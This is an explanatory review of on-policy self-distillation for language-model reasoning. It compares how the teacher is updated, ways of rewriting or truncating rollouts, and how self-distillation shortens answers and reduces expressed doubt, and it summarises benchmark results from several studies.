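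The student also has to learn when to write "Wait". A teacher with the solution in its prompt tends to lower the probability of "Wait" after a correct line, as in the earlier example with 14, and may raise it after a wrong one. The student has to tell correct lines from wrong ones without seeing the solution.

The paper's measurements are consistent with this account but don't test it directly. On the student's original rollouts, the self-teacher put 6 to 8% of its probability on words that often begin a correction, such as "Wait" and "Actually". On corrected versions of the rollouts, this fell below 2%. But these words also appear in valid reasoning, and the corrected versions were about one-ninth as long, so they lacked much of the exploratory text as well as the errors.

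### Rewriting the answer before distilling

In trajectory-refined distillation (TRD), the teacher rewrites the student's answer before the per-token comparison, with instructions to keep the useful parts. In self-distillation, the teacher has the reference solution while rewriting. Training then minimizes forward KL along the rewritten answer instead of the student's original. In the derivative example, the rewritten answer would say 6x + 2, and every later prefix would be correct.

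With Qwen3-8B, rewriting raised the share of correct training answers from 65.8% to 81.4%. Almost a fifth were still wrong, even though the model had the solution in its prompt.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the text on which they compared student and self-teacher, with the sampling budget held fixed. These are average scores in percent over five mathematics competition benchmarks:

| Text used for the comparison | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
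|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3 | 41.4 |
| Student's rollouts (ordinary OPSD) | 36.3 | 47.2 |
| Correct rollouts only, from eight attempts per problem | 36.0 | 49.4 |
| Answers by the larger Qwen3-14B | 36.1 | 49.3 |
| Reference solutions | 37.0 | 50.0 |
| Rewritten rollouts (TRD) | 37.7 | 50.1 |

For the larger model, mostly correct text from any source brought most of the gain, and the reference solutions did as well as the rewritten rollouts. This supports the idea that wrong prefixes are a problem, but gives less support to the claim that the text should stay close to the student's own writing. That closeness seems to have mattered only for the smaller model.

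Selecting correct rollouts did not help the smaller model, perhaps because making eight attempts per problem left fewer problems to train on. With eight attempts at every problem in the dataset, the smaller model reached 36.7%, but this took 42.9 hours, compared with 5.5 for TRD. GRPO scored 37.1% and 49.0% with the same GPU time as TRD. On code, TRD beat ordinary OPSD by about half a point or less.

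Rewriting also works with a separate teacher. With a frozen Qwen3-8B teacher that did not have the reference solutions, the 4-billion-parameter student reached 35.8% with ordinary distillation and 37.9% with TRD. Whether or not the teacher is separate, TRD gives up part of the original reason for on-policy training, because the student no longer practises on its own wrong prefixes, although it will still produce them in use.

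### Separate teachers and long answers

A long answer may take the teacher into unfamiliar text even without an identifiable error. Liu and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B begin answers to AIME problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The teacher reached the right answer less often as the student's part got longer. Their fitted curve for the teacher's accuracy falls from about 70% with no student text to 48% after 14,000 tokens. When the student had already gone through distillation, the curve fell to 31%.

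They call this decline supervision fidelity decay. The teacher's highest next-token probability fell along with its accuracy, but this probability stayed higher when the teacher continued its own text. Some of the fall in accuracy may be due to problem difficulty, since the longest rollouts tend to be on the hardest problems.

If the teacher gives every token the same probability, the advantage, log(T/S), is lowest for the tokens the student rates most likely, so training makes the student's predictions more even. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' argument that once the teacher's predictions become too spread out to distinguish between tokens, the reverse KL update reinforces the tokens the student already rates most likely. The feedback would still be useless as a guide to the right answer.

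These results may not carry over to self-distillation, because the teacher and student came from different base models. When the teacher was the student's own base model trained further with reinforcement learning, the two models assigned closely matching probabilities to the student's tokens throughout training. A self-teacher starts out even closer to the student, so the student's text should be more familiar to it.

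Their remedy, lookahead group reward, favours tokens that keep the teacher confident. Where the student is uncertain, the method tries each of the student's eight most likely next tokens and records the highest probability the teacher gives to any token that could follow it. It then compares the eight values with one another, much as GRPO compares rollouts. This raised the average score on six mathematics and code benchmarks from 31.6% to 33.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter student and from 45.8% to 48.4% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

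The effect depended on the length of the rollouts. For the smaller student, the average scores on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 were:

| Maximum rollout length in training | Ordinary distillation | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 36.4% | 33.9% |
| 9,000 tokens | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| 16,000 tokens | 37.4% | 38.6% |
| 39,000 tokens | 35.1% | 39.3% |

With ordinary distillation, the longest rollouts gave the worst result even though they supplied the most feedback. Shortening them to 9,000 tokens produced about half the improvement that lookahead produced at full length, with no extra computation.

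The teacher's confidence is only a rough measure of how good its feedback is. When Liu and colleagues gave the lookahead reward ten times its usual weight, the student learned to write repetitive text, which made the teacher confident but didn't solve the problems.

### Comparing several tokens after a bad prefix

Fu and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary distillation with a separate teacher. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell into a repetition loop. The teacher, OpenThinker3-7B, also gave the repeated tokens high probabilities because repetition is easy to predict, so the per-token signal did not penalize the loop.

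They also found that most of the student's sampled tokens had negative advantages at the start of training. The average must be negative because it equals minus the reverse KL, so this is not a fault in itself. But it means a few tokens with positive advantages, including fillers, can have a large influence when the update uses only one token per position. The gaps between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities also vary more at later positions, which makes the signal noisier there.

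An ablation on AIME 2024, with 32 attempts per problem, shows that their remedy of comparing the teacher's 32 most likely tokens was not enough on its own:

| Tokens compared | Ordinary sampling | Sampling without very unlikely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled token only | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| The teacher's most likely tokens | 17.7% | 23.6% |

The larger set helped only when the student's rollouts also avoided very unlikely tokens, which can lead to prefixes where the teacher's feedback is unreliable. The choice of tokens also matters. In training that alternated mathematics with a text-based household game, the average mathematics score was 41.7% with the teacher's most likely tokens and 28.4% with the student's most likely tokens plus the sampled token.

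For self-teachers, the closest evidence is a baseline in the TRD experiments. A reverse KL version of OPSD that used the teacher's 32 most likely tokens scored higher than the full-vocabulary forward KL version, by 0.6 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.0 points with the 8-billion-parameter one. The two versions differed in both divergence and token set, so it's unclear which caused the improvement. A larger token set also doesn't change the prefix, so the teacher's two peaks remain.

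### When a self-teacher repeats the student's error

A self-teacher's predictions may become too similar to the student's. *Knowing When to Teach* (Cho, Yoon et al., 2026) studied fixed Qwen3 self-teachers on mathematics in ten languages. In one Korean answer, the student repeatedly wrote that a regular dodecagon has ten sides. At tokens 36 and 180, the teacher's most likely token would have corrected the number to twelve. By token 314, the teacher also predicted ten, although the reference solution was still in its prompt.

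The researchers call this Teacher Drift. This teacher's weights never change, so the shift comes entirely from the growing prefix. They measured it with the geometric mean of the ratio of teacher to student probability over the tokens written so far. This mean generally rose towards 1 as answers grew longer, and rose earlier in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, for which the model has seen less training text.

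Agreement alone could be harmless, since both models should agree on routine text. So the researchers took problems that the student got wrong but the teacher solved from the beginning, and had the teacher continue from different points in the student's answer. The teacher succeeded less often when it continued from later points. Choosing these problems exaggerates the fall somewhat, because it guarantees a 100% success rate when the teacher starts from the beginning. But the result shows that the teacher often can't correct an answer that has gone wrong, even with a solution in its prompt.

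Their method, teachable on-policy self-distillation (TOPSD), uses both measurements:

1. The program finds the first point where the average ratio stays above 0.9 for four tokens in a row, and cuts the student's answer there.
2. The teacher continues from the cut.
3. If the teacher reaches the correct answer, the student trains on the part before the cut. Otherwise the program skips the answer.

The teacher's continuation serves only as a test, so the student still generates all the training text. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the high-difficulty problems of PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics benchmark. The "English context" version gives the teacher the problem and solution in English, as TOPSD does.

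| Model | Untrained | OPSD | OPSD, English context | TOPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.2 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.5 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.5 | 25.1 |

OPSD left the largest model's average accuracy flat because gains in some languages offset losses in others. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 34.9% in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, but fell from 24.1% to 21.6% in Japanese, Korean and Thai, and from 7.6% to 6.5% in the three languages with the least training text. TOPSD improved on the untrained model in all three groups. The evidence from English alone is weaker. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B scored 67.8% with OPSD and 71.1% with TOPSD, a difference of three correct answers out of 90.

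TOPSD discards most of the feedback. On average, it cut answers 7 to 10% of the way through, and rollouts stopped at 2,048 tokens, so the student trained on at most about 215 tokens per answer. With Qwen3-1.7B, cutting alone raised the score from 9.9% to 10.8%, and adding a check that the teacher could recover raised it to 11.6%. Training on the answers that failed this check, using only the part before the cut, gave 10.2%, slightly better than training on whole answers.

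Much of the benefit may therefore come from stopping early. The ablation doesn't separate the effect of a well-chosen cut from that of a short prefix. The 1,024-token limit that Zhao and colleagues use in OPSD is a simpler way to avoid the late positions where feedback seems least reliable. A fixed limit requires no extra computation, but it can't adapt to an error in the second line, and it gives the student no direct feedback on anything beyond the limit.

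### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

If feedback on long reasoning is unreliable, adding more of it should hurt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested this with SDPO on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes a chain of thought before its answer. Their standard runs applied the per-token loss only to the answer. A second set of runs applied it to the chain of thought as well. The teacher stayed fixed in both. Each cell below gives the score without and then with feedback on the chain of thought, in percent:

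| Trained on | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | BFCL (tool use) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 56.4 / 38.1 | 58.7 / 58.6 | 77.7 / 66.5 | 48.5 / 56.8 |
| Science | 55.6 / 42.1 | 61.6 / 55.1 | 74.8 / 73.1 | 51.9 / 57.1 |
| Tool use | 47.7 / 53.3 | 60.7 / 56.7 | 76.0 / 80.6 | 58.5 / 56.7 |

The untrained model scored 32.7% on AIME, 62.9% on GPQA, 76.3% on BFCL and 46.7% on LiveCodeBench. After mathematics training, feedback on the chain of thought removed about three-quarters of the AIME gain. It also hurt most of the other scores after mathematics or science training, though the LiveCodeBench score improved in both cases. After tool-use training, this feedback helped on BFCL and AIME.

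Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning itself. Tool-use traces are short and follow a fixed format, so most of their tokens affect the result. Long mathematical reasoning contains false starts, redundant checks and wrong intermediate claims, and per-token feedback can reinforce these too. During mathematics training, feedback on the chain of thought made answers longer and the student's predictions more spread out. Updating the teacher quickly made the damage much worse.

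This explanation fits the evidence that feedback becomes less reliable later in an answer, but the experiment did not measure reliability by position. The domains also differ in ways other than length. Training on tool use alone raised the AIME score by 15 points, so some of the changes on AIME must have a cause other than mathematical feedback.

A second model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, gave a different result. After mathematics training with a fixed teacher, it scored 51.3% on AIME without feedback on its chain of thought and 54.6% with it. On science questions from the SciKnowEval dataset, its score rose from 33.0% to 41.8%. Feedback on long reasoning can therefore help, and how much it helps may depend on the model as much as on the length of the text.

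## Moving teachers and fixed teachers

A self-teacher starts as an exact copy of the student. As the student learns, the training program can leave that copy unchanged, replace it with the student's latest weights, or do something in between. On one programming benchmark, this choice decided whether SDPO beat GRPO or fell well short of it.

### How a shared teacher compounds its own effect

The stop-gradient holds the teacher constant only within an update. If the teacher and student share weights, each update to the student also changes the teacher. The next target then comes from the new weights, with the privileged context still in the teacher's prompt, so training adds the context's effect to the student a second time.

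The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that at some position the student chooses between a direct phrase, such as "So the answer is", and a hedge, such as "Let me check", with a probability of 50% each. The log-odds of the direct phrase, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability, are then zero. Suppose also that having a solution in the prompt always adds 0.5 to these log-odds, whatever the model's weights.

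With a fixed teacher, the target log-odds are always 0.5, a probability of 62%. Once the student reaches that target, the gradient is zero and the student stops changing. With fully shared weights, the first target is also 0.5, but when the student has matched it, the teacher's log-odds are 1.0, then 1.5, and so on. After ten matched updates, the student's log-odds are 5, and it writes the direct phrase 99% of the time. A real update closes only part of the gap. If each one closed a tenth of it, the student would need 100 updates to reach 99%, but its log-odds would still keep rising after that.

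This loop doesn't depend on whether the direct phrase leads to correct answers, so the student could drift to 99% even on problems where checking would have helped.

### Averages and anchors

A common compromise is the EMA teacher, whose weights are an exponential moving average of the student's. After each update, the program moves the teacher's weights θ_T a small fraction ρ of the way towards the student's weights θ_S:

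$$\theta_T \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\theta_T + \rho\,\theta_S$$

In the illustration, if averaging the weights also averages the log-odds, a student that fully matches the teacher at every step always has log-odds 0.5 higher than the teacher's without the solution. Each step therefore moves the teacher by 0.5ρ, and after *n* steps the student has shifted by 0.5 + 0.5ρ(n − 1) in total. The shift grows linearly with *n*, so an EMA slows the drift without limiting it.

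The trust-region teacher does have a limit. Hübotter and colleagues describe it as an interpolation between the current teacher and the initial one. If the interpolation averages log-probabilities, the target is

$$\log T(v) = (1-a)\log T_0(v) + a\log T_\theta(v) - \log Z,$$

where T₀ uses the initial weights, T_θ uses the student's current weights, both have the privileged context in the prompt, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The name comes from constrained optimization. Among all distributions within a given KL divergence of T₀, the one closest to T_θ has this form.

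In the illustration, the trust-region target is *a* times the student's current shift, plus 0.5. The student stops moving when its shift equals the target, which happens at 0.5/(1 − a).

| Teacher | Matched updates | Student's probability of the direct phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | any number | 62% |
| Fully shared | 10 | 99% |
| EMA, ρ = 0.05 | 100 | 95% |
| EMA, ρ = 0.01 | 100 | 73% |
| Trust region, a = 0.01 | until it settles | 62% |
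| Trust region, a = 0.5 | until it settles | 73% |
| Trust region, a = 0.9 | until it settles | 99% |

Whether an EMA teacher behaves like a fixed one depends on the EMA rate and the length of the run. After 50 updates, the initial weights still make up 61% of the teacher at a rate of 0.01, but only 8% at 0.05.

### A moving teacher on programming problems

Hübotter and colleagues compared four teachers on LiveCodeBench v6, training Qwen3-8B with SDPO for up to 90 steps and three random seeds. The EMA and trust-region teachers both used a setting of 0.01. The figures are percentages with standard errors:

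| Teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 36.1 ± 1.6 | 29.8 ± 1.3 |
| Fixed | 48.8 ± 0.7 | 44.4 ± 0.2 |
| EMA | 49.3 ± 0.3 | 45.3 ± 0.2 |
| Trust region | 50.6 ± 0.9 | 45.6 ± 0.2 |

The fully shared teacher performed by far the worst. Its runs eventually diverged, and their average accuracy was only about two points above the untrained model's 27.9%. GRPO reached 41.2% in the main comparison on this benchmark, so SDPO needed some restraint on its teacher to beat GRPO.

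The differences among the other three are small. EMA's best accuracy is half a point higher than the fixed teacher's, which is within the error. Accuracy averaged over training is a steadier measure, and it is about one point higher for both slowly moving teachers than for the fixed one. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that the teacher improves by sharing what the student learns. They also found that the self-teacher's own answers became more accurate during training.

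The trust-region teacher's 1.8-point gain is hard to explain, though. If 0.01 is the weight on the current model, as in the formula above, this teacher is 99% the initial model, and in the illustration its student is within a fraction of a point of the fixed teacher's student. With three seeds, the gap may be partly chance.

### A fixed teacher in mathematics

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found the opposite in mathematics. They used SDPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long reasoning, on about 14,000 competition-style problems. An EMA teacher with a rate of 0.05 shortened answers and reduced accuracy more than a fixed teacher did, so they used a fixed teacher in their main experiments.

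Their explanation is the same loop as in the illustration. Training makes the student more confident, and when that student becomes the teacher and is also given the solution, its predictions become even more confident. The shorter answers fit this explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because any poor target could lower accuracy.

A fixed teacher limited the damage, but the model still lost a large part of its competition score when the teacher saw complete solutions. In the illustration, too, even the fixed teacher moves the student from 50% to 62%. If that first shift is already harmful, keeping the teacher's weights fixed won't prevent the harm.

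The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in model, subject, number of problems and kind of context. The EMA rate was also five times as high in the mathematics study as in the code study.

### No single rate wins

Wang and colleagues varied the rate while holding the model and the training recipe fixed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with SDPO for 50 steps on each of three subjects and tested it on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, tool use and code. The untrained model averaged 63.1%. The table gives the average after training, in percent:

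| Trained on | Fixed | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 68.6 | 68.6 | 69.1 | 68.4 | 63.7 |
| Tool use | 68.2 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| Science | 68.4 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 66.9 |

The best rate was 1% for mathematics, zero for tool use and 2% for science. Most of these gaps are too small to read much into, because each setting has one reported score and the paper's tables disagree by up to about a point on a few results. The drop in mathematics at 5% is clear. The AIME score was 34.4%, barely above the 32.7% before training, compared with 56.4% with the fixed teacher.

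In the tool-use row, scores fall and then recover as the rate rises. This pattern is hard to explain by drift or an outdated teacher alone, since scores should only fall if drift were the main problem and only rise if an outdated teacher were.

The fixed teacher also gave better results than the 5% teacher on most of the tasks the model had trained on, by 22 points in mathematics, 2.8 in tool use and 2.1 in programming. On the science questions, the fixed teacher's result was 69.5%, against 72.3% for the 5% teacher, so a fast-moving teacher can still be the better choice for learning one subject quickly.

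Two further results support caution about moving teachers in long reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 46.0% on AIME before mathematics training, 51.3% after training with a fixed teacher and 41.7% after training with a teacher that moved at a rate of 5%. The rate mattered even more in mathematics training when Wang and colleagues applied the per-token loss to the chain of thought as well as the answer. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trained this way, scored 38.1% on AIME with a fixed teacher, 37.7% at a rate of 1% and 8.1% at 5%. After tool-use training, it scored between 53% and 54% with all three teachers.

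In the training curves for the mathematics runs at 2% and 5%, the student's predictions became more spread out late in training, and the divergence between student and teacher grew. This contradicts the illustration, in which the student's predictions become more concentrated as it drifts. A feedback loop can evidently amplify noise or uncertainty as well as a confident style. In a longer sequence of subjects, the model with the 5% teacher collapsed.

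### Restart and freeze

An EMA teacher changes in two ways at once as the rate rises. It stays closer to the current student, and it also moves more from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues separated these effects with a schedule they call restart-and-freeze. The teacher stays frozen for ten steps, then jumps part or all of the way to the student's current weights, then freezes again:

$$\theta_T \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\theta_T + \gamma\,\theta_S \quad \text{every } k \text{ steps}$$

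With γ = 1, the teacher becomes a copy of the current student at each restart. For the comparison with an EMA, γ was set so that both teachers would replace the same share of their old weights over *k* steps. With an EMA rate of 5% and *k* = 10, γ is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40.

The match is approximate because the EMA mixes in all ten versions of the student, while the restart mixes in only the latest and then falls behind as the student keeps changing. If the student changes at a steady rate, the two teachers are about equally up to date on average over 50 steps, so the comparison mostly tests whether it matters that the target moves at every step.

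In mathematics, the average over five benchmarks rose from 65.34% with the 5% EMA to 71.84% with the matched restarts. Almost two-thirds of that gain came from AIME, which rose from 34.4% to 55.0%. The EMA run finished below the untrained model's average of 67.43%.

Copying the student completely at each restart did better still, averaging 72.94%, compared with 71.88% for the fixed teacher. This version beat the fixed teacher on all five benchmarks, though some margins are tiny. The 1.1-point gain on AIME is about five more correct answers out of 480.

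Wang and colleagues attribute the result to stability. With an EMA teacher, an accidental change in one update enters the next target, and because the loss applies at every token, the student can copy that change many times in one answer. Freezing the teacher for ten steps gives the student a consistent target for 320 questions before the teacher changes. The divergence between student and teacher fits this explanation. It declined gradually with the fixed teacher, which suggests a weakening signal, and rose and fell within bounds with the restarts.

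### What the illustration leaves out

If drift were all that mattered, complete restarts should have been the worst of these four options. The second column below applies the illustration to a run of 50 steps, assuming that the student matches the EMA teacher at every step and the other teachers by the end of each ten-step interval. The other columns give the measured scores in percent:

| Teacher | Predicted probability of the direct phrase | AIME | Average of five benchmarks |
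|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 62% | 56.4 | 71.9 |
| Restart, γ = 0.4 | 79% | 55.0 | 71.8 |
| EMA, ρ = 0.05 | 85% | 34.4 | 65.3 |
| Restart, γ = 1 | 92% | 57.5 | 72.9 |

The teacher with the most predicted drift produced the best scores. A refreshed teacher must therefore pass on something useful along with the accumulated habits, and in these runs that benefit outweighed the drift.

The illustration leaves it out because it assumes that the solution adds the same amount however much the student has learned. That may be roughly right for a habit of phrasing, but it is wrong for the content of a solution. In the derivative problem, a teacher with 14 in its prompt might give "14" a probability of 0.99. Once the student has learned to compute the answer and also gives it 0.99, the solution adds almost nothing at that position, and refreshing the teacher does no harm there. A model that has become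 better at calculus may also be better at following an unfamiliar but valid route in the student's answer, or at working out which line caused an error. Refreshing the teacher gives it these improvements, which a fixed teacher never gets.

The student's text should also be closer to what the updated teacher would generate, which could make the teacher's predictions more reliable late in training. No experiment here measures how much each of these effects contributes.

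The results also don't show that restarts are safe indefinitely. A 50-step run can include only four restarts that affect the student. If each one slightly strengthens an unwanted behavior, the harm might not be noticeable until the tenth or twentieth restart.

### The claimed trilemma

Yang and colleagues argue that no way of updating the teacher can work fully. Their trilemma holds that when teacher and student share parameters, and the student learns by matching the teacher's distribution, training can't have all three of these properties:

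- a stable objective, meaning that the target doesn't move between steps;
- sustained improvement, meaning that the training signal doesn't vanish;
- no information leakage from the references.

A fixed teacher has a stable objective, but its signal fades as the student approaches the average teacher. Yang and colleagues call this a capacity ceiling set by the initial model. A continuously updated teacher keeps supplying a signal, but its target moves. For that case they write the total gap between teacher and student, both with weights θ, as L(θ) and split its change over one step:

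$$L(\theta_{k+1}) - L(\theta_k) = \Delta_S + \Delta_T$$

The first part, Δ_S, is the student's progress towards the old teacher and is negative for a successful update. The second, Δ_T, comes from the change in the teacher and can have either sign. If it is positive and larger than the student's progress, the gap grows even though each update was successful. By their account, leakage occurs under either strategy. Periodic snapshots only trade the first property against the second.

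The tension is real, and the collapse of the fully shared teacher on code is a good example. But the argument is too weak to justify the word "impossibility".

A growing gap is not necessarily bad, because the objective can worsen when the teacher improves. Suppose the student gives the correct answer, "14", a probability of 0.70, and an update raises the teacher's probability from 0.90 to 0.99. If "16" is the only alternative, the forward KL rises from 0.12 to 0.31, so Δ_T is positive and large.

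The definition of sustained improvement has the reverse problem, because a signal that never vanishes can come from pure drift. In the illustration, the fully shared teacher stays 0.5 ahead forever and the student learns no mathematics. A vanishing signal may also mean that training has finished. A model that has fully absorbed a system prompt from a fixed teacher has no gradient left, which counts as a failure under this definition.

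The capacity ceiling can also be high. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 30% of a set of hard problems by itself and 98% with a full solution in its prompt. A student that could match that teacher would improve greatly before reaching the ceiling. The ceiling in the proof is lower because the student can match only the average teacher, but there the student is limited by missing information, which updating the weights wouldn't supply.

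In SDPO, a teacher with fixed weights can still change, because its prompt depends on the current student's rollouts. As the student solves more problems, more of the teacher's prompts contain a correct solution, so the target can improve. This may be why students outperformed the initial teacher on LiveCodeBench. Before training, the self-teacher's accuracy was 42.5% with the usual feedback, while the student trained with the fixed-weight teacher averaged 44.4% during training and peaked at 48.8%. OPSD's reference solutions come from a dataset, so its fixed teacher can't improve this way.

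The claim about leakage rests on the unproved argument that gradient noise accumulates in the weights. Yang and colleagues add that with a moving teacher the process reinforces itself, because the weights come to encode features that predict the reference, and these features make the teacher more sensitive to it. This is possible, but sensitivity could also fall, because a student that learns to work out the content of the reference for itself should become less sensitive to seeing it. Yang and colleagues assert that sensitivity never falls, but they do not measure it.

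The three-way trade-off is also logically odd, because if leakage occurs under every strategy, no strategy gets two of the three properties by giving up the third. This leaves a trade-off between stability and freshness, and a separate claim that matching an informed teacher always leaks. That claim doesn't apply to shared instructions such as a system prompt.

The experiments suggest that a teacher between fixed and fully shared can work better than either extreme. On code, the EMA and trust-region teachers did at least as well as the fixed teacher and far better than the fully shared one. On mathematics, periodic restarts beat both the fixed teacher and the 5% EMA. The trilemma is correct that no schedule gives both perfect stability and perfect freshness, but a training run doesn't need either.

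### When to anchor the teacher

A fixed teacher is the natural choice when the initial model, with the right prompt, already behaves as the student should. The clearest case is a shared instruction, such as "answer briefly", used as the privileged context. The goal is a student that writes as the original model does under that instruction. Any update to the teacher moves the target away from this goal, because the new teacher is already brief and is told to be brief again, so the answers may keep getting shorter.

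A fixed teacher is also the safer default for long reasoning with complete solutions in the prompt, especially at high learning rates or in long runs. In that setting, the context strongly affects how the answer is written, and fast EMA teachers did the most damage. A fixed teacher also has no update rate to tune, and in the mathematics runs a poorly chosen rate hurt results far more than a well-chosen one improved them.

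Anchoring lowered measured accuracy only slightly, by an average of about one point on code and one point in mathematics compared with the best moving teachers, and by nearly three points on science questions compared with the 5% EMA. The loss could be larger in longer runs or with feedback that is hard to use. A teacher given only an error message has to diagnose the fault, and a fixed teacher will be no better at this at the end of training than at the start. In such cases, occasional restarts look like the most promising alternative, provided that someone checks accuracy on held-out problems and answer length before each one.

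A fixed or EMA teacher also needs memory for its own copy of the weights, about 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model at the usual 16-bit precision, while a fully shared teacher needs no extra copy. A trust-region teacher that averages log-probabilities has to run both the initial and the current model over every rollout. In one common setup, used in OPSD, training changes only a small set of added weights. A fixed teacher then needs almost no extra memory, because switching those weights off restores the initial model.

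## Shorter answers, less expressed doubt and less variety

A self-teacher with a solution in its prompt can reach the answer with little searching, whether its weights are updated or fixed. A student trained on the teacher's predictions often writes shorter answers with fewer expressions of doubt. Researchers disagree about whether this change makes the student more efficient or removes something it needs.

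### The favourable reading

Hübotter and colleagues see the shorter answers as a gain in efficiency. On science questions and tool use, models trained with SDPO were more accurate overall than models trained with GRPO, and their answers were less than a third as long on average. In chemistry, Olmo3-7B-Instruct's answers were up to 11 times shorter with SDPO.

One of their examples is a four-option question about how a molecule divides between octanol and water. After 50 training steps with GRPO, Qwen3-8B generated a 5,549-token answer that included "Wait" 25 times and "Hmm" five times. The answer repeated one calculation four times, included a comment about going in circles, and ended with the wrong option. After 50 steps with SDPO, the model reached the right option in 764 tokens. The researchers judged "Wait" and "Hmm" to be filler in such answers and suggested that per-token feedback removes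 it.

That judgement fits the example, but a single multiple-choice question is weak evidence. The length ratios compare SDPO with GRPO, which can lengthen answers, so they don't show how much SDPO shortened answers relative to the untrained model.

### Fewer doubts with a solution in view

Kim and colleagues argue that many of these words are useful in mathematics, because "Wait" often starts a check that finds a mistake. They call putting uncertainty into words epistemic verbalization, and measure it by counting ten words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". To test the list, they had GPT-5 extract expressions of doubt from 9,600 reasoning traces by eight models. The ten words accounted for 75 to 93% of the most common expressions.

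They then picked 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in one to four of eight attempts, and varied what its prompt contained. The last column divides their word counts by answer length:

| Added to the problem | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words per answer | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its chain of thought | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
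| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The full solution cut uncertainty words from 182.5 to 8.8 per answer. Most of the drop came from shorter answers, but the words also became a third as frequent relative to answer length.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the more the prompt reveals about a correct response, the less doubt the model expresses. But in the second row, the prompt includes a solution without its chain of thought, which leaves a final write-up of about 640 tokens. This more than doubled accuracy, yet the model still wrote almost as much and expressed almost as many doubts. Having a complete line of reasoning to follow may matter more than knowing the answer. Their information-theoretic argument doesn't settle this, because it shows that the full solution is at least as informative as the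 other two texts but doesn't rank those two.

Asking the model to express doubt restored little of it. When prompted to solve the problem from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible, the model wrote 31.4 uncertainty words in 3,098 tokens. Training with this prompted model as the teacher reduced the harm only slightly.

### Fine-tuning on correct answers

To find out whether the change in manner affects ability, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on two sets of 800 answers, all of them correct. The model had written one set unaided, at about 12,000 tokens per answer, and the other with full solutions in view, at about 2,000. Scores are in percent:

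| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Trained on unaided answers | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Trained on solution-guided answers | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Training on the solution-guided answers greatly harmed the model, even though the answers contained no errors. They leave out the search for a solution because the solution was already provided, and a model that learns to copy them also leaves out the search, even when it doesn't have the solution.

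The experiment doesn't isolate expressed doubt as the cause. The harmful answers were also a sixth as long, so they contained fewer intermediate calculations and alternative approaches as well as fewer hedges.

### On-policy training

Kim and colleagues' SDPO runs in mathematics, with a fixed teacher, suggest that on-policy self-distillation can lower a model's scores even though it trains on the student's own text. With full solutions in the teacher's prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 40.7% of its AIME 2024 score, which would take it from 54.7% to about 32%, and roughly 15% of its AMC 2023 score. GRPO slightly raised both scores, AIME from 54.7% to 56.0% and AMC from 89.3% to 91.1%. Removing the chain of thought from the solutions made SDPO's drops smaller, but the model still scored lower than it had before training.

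The relative drop in score on AIME 2024 was 12.1% for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct also got worse. SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, and lowering it to GRPO's rate delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

Expressed doubt fell along with accuracy. A language model counted 57% fewer uncertainty expressions in the DeepSeek model's answers after SDPO and 14% more after GRPO. The feedback suggests a reason for the drop, since the self-teacher's predictions differed from the student's 1.9 to 6.8 times as much on uncertainty words as on an average token.

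The result was more mixed when Qwen3-8B answered without thinking mode. SDPO halved the length of its answers and raised its score on AMC 2023, the easier test, from 67% to 73%, but its AIME 2024 score fell from 25% to 23%. GRPO gained about 36 points on AMC 2023 with much longer answers, so SDPO missed most of the improvement available on that test.

### Penalizing words of doubt

These results are correlational, since SDPO changes many things at once. Kim and colleagues therefore tried removing the uncertainty words without a self-teacher. They trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO but capped the advantage of each of the ten uncertainty words at −0.5, which made the words less likely even in correct answers.

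The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, but less than with SDPO. The researchers suggest the drop may have been smaller because the list doesn't cover every way of expressing doubt.

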